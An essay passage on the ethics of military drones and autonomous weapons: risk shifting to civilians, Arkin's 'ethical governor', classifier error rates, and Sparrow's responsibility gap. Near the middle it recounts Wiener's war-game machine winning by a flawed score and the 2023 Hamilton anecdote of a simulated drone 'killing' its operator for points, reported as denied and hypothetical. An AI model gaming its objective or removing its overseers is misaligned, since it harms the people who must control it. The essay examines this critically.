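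The argument about cameras depends on the equipment of 2010. It also leaves out an advantage of robots. A soldier who bursts into a room may have to shoot at once to stay alive, while a robot's operator can wait for a clearer picture because only the machine is at risk. The argument about winning over the population would hold even if the cameras were perfect, but it applies only to wars where that is a goal. Only the appeal to the soldier's profession would rule out armed robots generally, and it conflicts with an argument a philosopher published in the same year.

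### A duty to use uncrewed weapons

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. He based this on his "principle of unnecessary risk", under which anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal may not expose that person to deadly risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

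Suppose a commander has a justified mission to destroy a missile launcher, and a drone can do it as well as a piloted aircraft. Sending the pilot would risk his life for no gain. On Strawser's principle that is wrong, so she must send the drone. Bomb disposal makes the principle hard to deny, because hardly anyone would defend an officer who ordered a technician to kneel beside a bomb when a working robot was available.

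The duty applies only if the war is just, because in an unjust war the commander should not be attacking at all. The drone must also be about as capable as the crewed aircraft and no worse at sparing civilians. If these conditions are met, whoever wants to send a person bears the burden of proof, much as the Senate committee had proposed in 2006.

Strawser and Shay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. His principle allows risk that serves the mission, and she argues that risk does serve the mission in a counterinsurgency, because people trust soldiers who share their danger. They disagree about risk that serves no further purpose, and here Strawser has the better case. Society asks soldiers to accept danger because protecting others often requires it. When protecting others no longer requires it, it is hard to see who benefits from the danger.

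Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, had raised a deeper objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. Kahn argues that their enemies may still kill them because each side threatens the other and acts in self-defence. Soldiers have this licence, he writes, only while they "stand in a relationship of mutual risk". The paradox is that a state naturally tries to make its own soldiers safe, but if it succeeds completely, the enemy no longer threatens them and they lose their justification for killing. Kahn thinks such a state would have to act more like a police force, which may use violence only against people who are themselves guilty.

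As a general objection to drones, this would also apply to artillery crews and bomber pilots, who have long killed soldiers who could not reach them. Few people regard an artillery barrage as murder for that reason. A drone's operator may also use force to protect others, not only himself. If an enemy column is about to attack infantry or a town, he may strike it even though it cannot reach him. Kahn's view is more persuasive when the target is a single suspect far from any battlefield who is not about to attack anyone. The strike then looks like a punishment, and it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of guilt.

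### Does the danger move to civilians?

Protecting soldiers can harm others even if it is fair to the enemy's army. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask whether a country that sends machines shifts risk from its own soldiers to foreign civilians. They write about autonomous weapons, replying to Robert Sparrow's claim that nobody could be responsible for such a weapon's crimes, but note that remotely operated weapons shift risk in the same way.

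They explain what makes a redistribution unfair with four imaginary policies, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are to be expected. A government can choose among these measures:

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
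| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because one million people now face five times their original risk for the benefit of the rest, and no one could justify that to them. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, with the same number of deaths. Simpson and Müller argue that H is not available in war, because a robot removes the risk to the soldiers it replaces but cannot do the same for civilians in its path.

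Whether robots resemble F or G depends on how the risk that an all-human force poses to civilians (r1) compares with the risk from a force with robots (r2). If r2 is greater than r1, the country is protecting its soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk, and Simpson and Müller hold that it must not use the robots. If r2 is smaller, civilians benefit too, even if soldiers benefit more. The country must still make r2 as low as technology allows.

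In these terms, Shay's point about cameras was that r2 exceeded r1 for the armed ground robots of her day. If so, Strawser's duty didn't apply to them either, because it holds only if the drone is no worse at sparing civilians. Simpson and Müller expect robots to pass most easily where civilians seldom go, such as under water or in combat between aircraft. Passing is much harder in a house in a crowded town.

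But r1 is the risk to civilians from soldiers fighting the same war. If a government goes to war only because it has robots, civilians would have faced no risk from that war without them, so even robots that put civilians at very little risk make them worse off. Simpson and Müller call this "threshold objection" serious and do not resolve it.

### Whether cheaper force means more force

To see how the objection works, suppose that a government faces ten disputes. Winning the least important is worth the lives of 10 of its soldiers to it, the next 20, and so on up to 100. It would lose 60 soldiers in any of these wars. It fights only when winning is worth more than the lives lost, so it fights over the four disputes worth 70 or more.

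Robots now cut the government's expected losses to 15 per war, so it fights over every dispute worth 20 or more. That makes nine wars, five of which it would not have fought without robots. In general, if robots lower the expected losses from C to c, they add wars over disputes whose value V is greater than c but no greater than C.

Suppose also that each war fought by soldiers kills 200 foreign civilians, and that robots are more careful and kill 150.

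| | Soldiers only | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wars fought | 4 | 9 |
| The government's own dead, per war | 60 | 15 |
| The government's own dead, in total | 240 | 135 |
| Foreign civilians killed, per war | 200 | 150 |
| Foreign civilians killed, in total | 800 | 1,350 |

Each war is safer for civilians than it would have been with soldiers (r2 is below r1), yet far more civilians die across all the wars. To keep the total from rising, robots would have to kill fewer than 89 civilians per war. The government sees its own losses fall by almost half and may sincerely believe it has made war more humane.

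Real governments also weigh money, allies and the chance of retaliation, and an opponent who knows that the other side will fight may give in beforehand. How many wars robots add depends on how many disputes leaders would fight over only if robots reduced casualties, and on whether casualties deter leaders at all. Warner was sure that they did. Shay cites studies that found the American public willing to accept casualties when it supported the reasons for a war and believed the government would see it through. If both are partly right, robots should affect the decision to fight least when the public strongly supports a war and most when it cares little about it.

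Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argued in *Robot Guardians* (2013) that fear of casualties also stops governments from rescuing people from massacre, and that remotely operated vehicles could make them more willing to intervene. Whether making war easier to start is good or bad therefore depends on which additional wars governments would enter.

Military practice offers some support for the idea that reducing the risk to soldiers makes force easier to use. Ehrhard found that drones over Vietnam and China flew mostly where commanders would not have sent a pilot. Shay, defending the Predator, similarly observes that it could strike in countries such as Yemen, where an American invasion would have been politically catastrophic. Without drones, the United States would probably not have attacked some of those targets.

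In May 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. A poll like this cannot show whether using drones increased support for the attacks, because many of those people might have approved of the same attacks by piloted aircraft. Researchers can test this with an experiment in which they give randomly chosen groups the same story and change only the weapon.

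James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments of this type in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015). They asked Americans whether they would support possible military operations, varying the means of attack. Support was higher for drone strikes than for sending ground troops. The threshold objection predicts this result for voters, but it is leaders who decide whether to use force. The comparison with ground troops may also overstate what drones changed. The United States had already fought in Kosovo using piloted aircraft, without American combat deaths, so some of the reluctance to use force had gone before armed drones arrived.

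For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through international crises in which an opponent shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone, and they had to choose a response. Those who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and argues that with no dead or captured pilot, there is less anger and less need to retaliate.

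A real crisis in June 2019 followed the same pattern. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. There had also been little reaction when China destroyed an American drone in 1964.

So drones may make governments readier to start using force but less likely to escalate when they lose a machine. The second effect does not cancel the first, because the players who showed restraint in Lin-Greenberg's war games had suffered no deaths on their own side, and a country whose people have been killed by a drone has no such reason to hold back. The players also risked nothing if they misjudged. The evidence is stronger for an increase in small attacks than in large wars.

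### What is left for leaders and voters to answer for

Using remote-controlled robots to spare soldiers does little to obscure who is responsible for firing, because the operator still chooses the target. He also has less excuse for firing too soon. The crews of the Vincennes and of the Patriot battery in Kuwait believed they were about to be attacked and had minutes at most. An operator who risks only a machine can usually wait. If he fires too soon and kills a civilian, he cannot claim that he feared for his life, though he may be able to claim that the camera showed him too little.

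Parents, legislators and generals all have reasons to question a war beforehand if it will kill many of their own country's soldiers. Robots weaken those reasons, but the decision to fight is no less serious for the people on the other side. The leaders who make that decision then carry more of the moral responsibility, because there is less to stop them from using force when they want to, yet they are less likely to have to explain themselves.

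The Libyan war of 2011 shows how this can work in law. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must generally end US involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves it. In June 2011, when the bombing had passed that limit, the Obama administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the law. It argued, among other things, that the US had no ground troops in Libya and faced no serious threat of casualties. Most of the aircraft had crews and only some were drones, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to a robot force. On that reading, the safer a president makes American forces, the longer he can bomb another country without asking Congress. Congress could close the gap by making the limit depend on the force used, regardless of the danger to those using it.

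When robots replace soldiers, voters lose a source of knowledge about the war as well as a reason to object to it. Simpson and Müller mention the worry that a government with such weapons could fight without the people's consent, which is harder to do when it has to mobilise them. Citizens who had no way of learning about a strike can hardly share the blame for it. But American newspapers reported the drone strikes in Pakistan for years before the government openly acknowledged them, so readers could ask who was being killed even if they had no son or daughter in danger.

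## 2006 onwards: the claim that robots would obey the laws of war better than soldiers

In July 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began a project for the US Army on how to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. He delivered his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, in September 2009. Most earlier arguments for military robots were about sparing one's own soldiers, but Arkin argued that robots could also spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) he wrote that no machine would behave perfectly in battle, but that he was convinced robots could behave better than soldiers can. If he is right, robots pass the test that Simpson and Müller later proposed, because they put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would.

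Arkin had autonomous weapons in mind. He explained in a later paper for the United Nations that a person would still give each robot its mission, much as an officer gives one to a soldier.

### Why a robot might behave better

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself, because commanders can sacrifice it. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching driver is a suicide bomber may shoot, because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait or move closer for a better look, even at the risk of being blown up, so it never needs to shoot before identifying a threat.

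Robots also feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin adds that they need not interpret new information to fit what they already expect, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. He expects them to sense more than people can, with equipment such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what everyone does and report crimes, and its presence alone might deter some crimes.

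Several of these advantages do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can also wait safely, and a robot can report crimes with a camera and a radio without being armed. To justify removing the operator, Arkin has to rely mainly on emotion, biased thinking and the speed at which a machine combines information. The Vincennes case supports him on bias, since the ship's computer had the correct data and the crew misread them. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado is a counterexample, because its software misclassified the plane, an error not caused by stress or fear.

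Emotions can also protect people. To show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, Arkin cites Second World War interviews in which only 15 per cent of the men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. The figures come from the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and historians have since questioned them. But if they are even partly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a machine without anger would also lack that reluctance.

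### What US troops in Iraq said in 2006

Arkin drew his main evidence about soldiers from an Army mental health team's survey, which Shay also cited. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to a news report on ReliefWeb. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that the survey had run since 2003, but that this was the first time it asked about battlefield ethics. The table gives Arkin's figures, except for those on torture, which come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

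| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

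About 10 per cent of respondents admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent said their unit changed the rules of engagement (the orders on when to use force) to accomplish its mission.

Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction in people who had seen friends killed, and that the troops had not acted on such thoughts. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who admitted mistreating someone. But Wood notes that "mistreatment" covered stealing, needlessly damaging property, and hitting or kicking a person, so the figure does not measure how often troops killed civilians unlawfully. It may also understate mistreatment, because people have reasons to hide such conduct even in a survey.

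The finding that best supports Arkin is that troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. Losing a member of one's team was also associated with more violations. A machine that cannot get angry would not have the problem of anger. But the survey covers only human behavior. Showing that robots would do better would require comparing how often robots and soldiers unlawfully harm civilians in similar situations.

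The same answers suggest that better training would be a simpler remedy, since it requires no new kind of weapon. A third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. The Army later tried such training. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* describes a 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Christopher Warner and colleagues, in which soldiers of an infantry brigade used film clips to discuss dilemmas involving civilians. Afterwards, the soldiers said they treated noncombatants better and were more willing to report comrades for misconduct. This evidence is also self-reported.

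### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Arkin's laboratory wrote software that it called an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor stands between that part and the weapons. In the prototype, a simulated uncrewed aircraft, an attack had to pass these checks:

1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". One statement says whether the system has identified the target with enough certainty. Planners set the required level before the mission.
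2. It retrieves the rules in force. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. Obligations, such as "engage enemy convoys", come from the rules of engagement alone.
3. It compares the proposed attack with every prohibition. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If it finds none, the aircraft holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
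5. It estimates civilian harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the least harmful option.
6. It compares that harm with the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the aircraft does not fire.

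The prototype allowed no civilian harm for a target of importance 1, low harm for importance 2, medium harm for 3 and 4, and high harm for 5. The designers called these values hypothetical. They also made up the weapon data. For example, they gave a Hellfire missile a 20 per cent chance of success against a small convoy and assumed it could hurt civilians within 20 feet. A 500-pound bomb had a 90 per cent chance, but could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet.

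In one test, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which triggered a prohibition. In another, a convoy was passing between a hospital and a block of flats, near a standing taxi. An obligation to attack convoys applied, and the convoy's importance was set at 2. The governor rejected release points from which the bomb would damage either building and found one that would spare both, although the people in the taxi might die.

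### What the responsibility advisor records

The governor does not determine who should answer for the taxi. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", which is meant to settle that before the mission begins.

The operator enters his name, military identity number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks them. He selects a mission that a superior has already approved. For each obligation to use force, he must confirm that he knows it, and the program then shows him real cases that raise a similar ethical problem. It also shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

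Arkin and colleagues also considered letting people override the governor. An operator who thinks an attack is a mistake can stop it at once, without giving a reason. To fire when the governor forbids it, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must separately send authorization codes. The program lists the rules they are about to break and reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers admit it might be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

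The advisor would make it easier to find out who authorized a mission. It would also put on record the people who write the rules, because they must accept responsibility for them. But an operator could type his name without understanding the rules, just as people routinely tick boxes beside terms they have not read. Even if he understood them, he would not know which vehicles would come down the road. If the error was in the rules or the sensors, an armed force could also use the operator's signature to protect itself, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

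### What the prototype demonstrated

The governor applied its rules in the intended order, and the advisor displayed the right warnings. However, the designers had only partly built the advisor. In its feasibility test, an experimenter pretended to be an inexperienced user, so the test could not show whether the warnings would change a real operator's decisions.

The cemetery test was based on a 2006 event in which US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The software therefore reproduced a decision that people had already got right. Another test was based on video of an American helicopter crew that fired on three men planting a bomb and wounded one of them. The pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. For a similar mission, the advisor displayed the rules that protect the wounded and prisoners. Arkin hoped to prevent crimes such as killing a wounded man,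 but a real robot would have to notice that the man was wounded and no longer fighting.

The designers called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research, and the whole procedure depends on it. If the governor's input describes a line of buses as an "enemy convoy", the governor can apply every rule correctly and still bomb them. Arkin listed better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with turning the laws of war into a form a machine can use.

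The US Army paid for the research but made no public commitment to use it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon. He later adapted the governor for health care robots, as he told Robohub, a robotics website.

### The purpose put into the machine

Even a robot that recognizes everything correctly may not do what its users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

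Wiener imagined a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be extinct before there had been enough of them. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do. The designers would have to define what counted as winning, and the machine would learn whatever policy met that definition. If the definition left out something the country cared about, the machine might win by the rules and sacrifice the country. Wiener compared this with folk tales about magic that grants wishes literally. He wrote that when people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to be certain that they have given it the goal they want and not something that resembles it.

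He also explained that an off switch may not help, because a fast machine may finish before the person at the switch knows that something is going wrong. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has the same problem when given half a second to veto a shot.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, disagreed with Wiener. He had written the draughts program that Wiener cited as an example of a machine able to beat its programmer. In his reply in *Science*, partly reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", because computers had greatly helped human progress.

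Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without assuming it has a will, and his point helps to trace responsibility back to people. But Wiener's war-game machine has no will either, and it does harm by following instructions that differ from what people wanted. Even if nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, as Samuel claimed, the machine can still do harm when people put in the wrong thing.

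Arkin's design reduces this danger. Its rules are written out, so an officer can read them before the mission, and the system can't apply any changes it learns until the mission is over. But a rule such as "engage enemy convoys" is still a substitute for what the commander wants, like the outline of a truck in the lieutenant's munition. If the convoy is driving to a meeting point to surrender, the commander would want the aircraft to hold its fire. The governor will attack unless someone has written a rule for that case and the sensors supply the facts that trigger it.

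In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London that a drone in a simulation had scored points for destroying missile sites and had "killed" its operator because he kept calling off attacks. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. No drone did this, even in a simulation, but the story is often told as proof that one did. It illustrates how a badly chosen score could reward a machine for removing human control.

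### Recognizing civilians, surrender and excessive harm

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, attacked Arkin's assumption about recognition in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010). Soldiers who fight insurgents often have to judge from behaviour who is a fighter, because a man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a shepherd or a guard at a wedding. Sharkey said that no sensor could make this judgement. He also said that better cameras would not be enough, because programmers need a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply. The law defines civilians largely as people who do not belong to the armed forces, and they lose their protection while they take part in the fighting.

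Surrender poses a similar problem. A white flag or raised hands are easy to describe, but a wounded man may be unable to raise his hands, and an enemy may raise his as a trick. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. The brigade said the Russian soldiers had held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. People were controlling the machines and could read the sign. An autonomous weapon would have to recognize an offer that nobody had programmed it to expect.

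Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that cause the least civilian harm, which the governor does when it searches for a release point. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies the remaining harm. In the prototype, a person settled that question with the scale from 1 to 5, deciding that importance 2 permits low harm before anyone knew that the harm would fall on the people in a taxi.

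The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that no such scale can replace human judgment, because the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, need people to interpret them for each situation. We expect a court to hear a case before it punishes someone, even if a formula would usually give the same result. Asaro holds that killing likewise requires a person who considers the particular case and can answer for the decision.

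Arkin replies to most of these objections. He argues that a robot can hold its fire and look for a better view when its identification of a target is uncertain, so weak recognition does not have to lead to more civilian deaths. He compares robots with real soldiers, who also mistake shepherds for insurgents, rather than with a perfect judge. He wants armies to use such robots only for narrow tasks, alongside soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he even supported a moratorium until the machines could meet the required standard.

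These replies answer Sharkey's objection if engineers can make recognition good enough, which would need to be tested. They do not answer Asaro, who would object even to a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Someone whose family lives near the front might reasonably care more about the number of mistakes, but would also need evidence that robots make fewer.

### Twenty combatants among a thousand people

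Holding fire when unsure works only if the robot's confidence estimates are accurate. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a market are combatants. A classifier, a program that sorts sensor data into categories, recognizes 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 combatants and about 20 of the 980 civilians. It has sorted about 98 per cent of the people correctly, yet a weapon that attacked everyone it flagged would hit more civilians than combatants.

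The result depends on how common combatants are. If they make up a share p of the people present, and the classifier flags a share s of the combatants and a share f of the civilians, then the proportion of flagged people who really are combatants is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The same classifier gives these results in different places:

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Flagged people who are combatants |
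|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

A manufacturer could therefore test a weapon at a military camp, report that more than nine in ten of its targets were combatants, and sell it to an army that uses it in a town. Most of its victims there could be civilians, even with the same software.

Planners can require more certainty. If a stricter setting flagged only 0.2 per cent of civilians but also found only 60 per cent of the combatants, the weapon would flag 12 of the 20 combatants and 2 civilians in the market. A commander under attack might want the looser setting back because the weapon would miss the other 8 combatants. A second check with the original error rates would leave about 18 combatants and fewer than one civilian flagged, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, and two programs analysing the same blurred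 picture are likely to make the same mistake.

### New conditions and deliberate deception

The example assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they change with the weather, the camera and the enemy. *Defense One* reported in 2021 on an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to find a missile from images taken at a slant. On images from another sensor, taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. This is dangerous for a design like Arkin's, because a certainty threshold does not stop a program that assigns high certainty to wrong answers.

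Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images, identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. A tank is much easier to recognize than an insurgent without a uniform. Image recognition has improved since then, so armies may now have more accurate software.

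An enemy will also look for a robot's weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test with eight Marines. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while the Marines walked around. On the seventh day the Marines had to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, so it missed even the pair giggling under the box, whom a human guard would have noticed.

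Besides hiding, an enemy who knows that the governor never fires near a cultural landmark can park beside one, and an enemy who wants to discredit the robot's owner could disguise a civilian truck as a military one. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they can grow suspicious and warn the next patrol. If a thousand robots run the same program, a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest until someone changes the software.

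### What is known from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent figure from the field comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to a target hit it about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. This is strong evidence that self-steering software helps when jamming cuts the radio link. But an operator usually picks the target first, so the figure does not measure how often software would choose correctly.

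Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how often its software mistakes a civilian for a soldier or a civilian car for a military one. Investigators cannot calculate that rate from a single strike, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia discussed later, because they would also need to know how many people and vehicles the software examined and left alone.

No armed force is known to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that compares an autonomous weapon with soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. Arkin's claim therefore remains untested, nearly two decades after he started his project. An army could test it by giving soldiers and software the same recordings from a real conflict, with surrendering and wounded people among those shown, and comparing whom each would have attacked.

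## 2007 onwards: who can be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity

Even a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would sometimes kill people it should have spared. When a soldier does this, a court can try him. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that a court would have nobody to try if a machine did it, and concluded that armed forces must not use such machines.

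### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft recognizes the surrender but attacks for reasons of its own, such as to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners or to frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

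His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An armed force fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. It is equally unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
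5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow bases the first premise on what we owe an enemy. If nobody answers for killing people, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

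Sparrow would blame programmers who had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes responsibility. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its makers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those acts to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Commanders who order long-range artillery to fire accept that some shells may go astray, and they answer for any deaths that result. Sparrow thinks it may be right to treat merely unpredictable weapons the same way. But if a machine really chose its own targets, an officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. If she were punished, it would be for decisions she did not control.

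The machine itself can be held responsible only if it can be punished. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it proved innocent. He doubts that machines will ever be capable of this. If they were, sending them into battle would no longer spare anyone, because their deaths would matter as much as soldiers' deaths.

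Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. A child with a rifle makes decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control whom he shoots. But he does not understand the moral significance of his actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to likewise fall between a tool and a responsible person for the foreseeable future.

Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow did not expect the requirement to last. Battles are getting faster and enemies can attack radio links, so armed forces' reasons for buying robots are also reasons to let the robots choose targets. He added that a person who approves an attack may rely on a computer's description of the battlefield, as a fighter pilot does when software marks an aircraft as hostile.

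### Which weapons the argument covers

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn while they operate. As Oimann (2023) explains in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, developers are usually at fault if a machine does not perform as they specified. If it does perform as specified but someone uses it unlawfully, the user is usually at fault. Matthias argued that neither rule fits a machine that changes its own behaviour during use, because nobody has enough control over what it does.

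Simpson and Müller point out that Sparrow's responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias's. It arises only with a machine that acts for reasons and, to some extent, chooses its own ends, whereas Matthias's arises with any machine that adapts in ways people cannot fully predict.

The replies to Sparrow work better for some kinds of weapon than for others. A profile weapon, like the lieutenant's munition, attacks whatever fits a description that people wrote. A trained weapon has learned from examples what a target looks like, and nobody can list in advance everything it will mistake for one. The third kind, Sparrow's machine, chooses its own goals, and no armed force is known to have one. Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery.

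### Does the machine decide anything?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. He holds that if a machine really decides, it is an agent and bears responsibility itself. If it does not, it is more like an institution in physical form, with rules for action that people set beforehand. In that case, he argues, we should look for the people responsible as we do when an institution causes harm.

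In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman also regards the autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool because, although it can cause harm that matters morally, it cannot deserve praise or blame.

Sparrow's best answer to Robillard is the example of a child soldier. A nine-year-old decides whom to shoot, yet few people would want a court to sentence him as a war criminal. Someone can therefore make decisions without being responsible for them, and Robillard would have to show that this could never be true of a machine. His argument is stronger for a profile weapon, which does nothing that resembles a child's decision.

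Even there, Robillard shows only that people are responsible, not which people. Hundreds may each have contributed a little to a weapon, a difficulty philosophers call the "problem of many hands". Oimann argues that this problem differs from the responsibility gap, because a group such as a company or an army can be responsible even when it seems unfair to blame any one member.

### What a commander controls

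*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) is the most detailed attack on the third premise. Himmelreich accepts that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control, but thinks that commanders control more than Sparrow allows. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations where she gave it, and in none where she did not.

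Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The weapon bombs the compound if she gives the order and not otherwise, so she controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out. Suppose instead she orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it loses contact with her and bombs a particular group of people. She did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the weapon would have attacked someone else or no one.

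But she did control whether there was an armed machine over the region that might bomb somebody. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome". To show that controlling such an outcome can be enough for responsibility, he imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, yet nobody would excuse him for that reason.

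Himmelreich then sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this particular group.
- People are responsible only for what they control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of this particular group.

Himmelreich gives up the last claim and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk. Other philosophers give up the second claim, because they think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend partly on luck. Himmelreich thinks luck makes no difference, so if two officers launch identical weapons at the same risk and only one weapon kills surrendering soldiers, both officers are responsible for the same thing.

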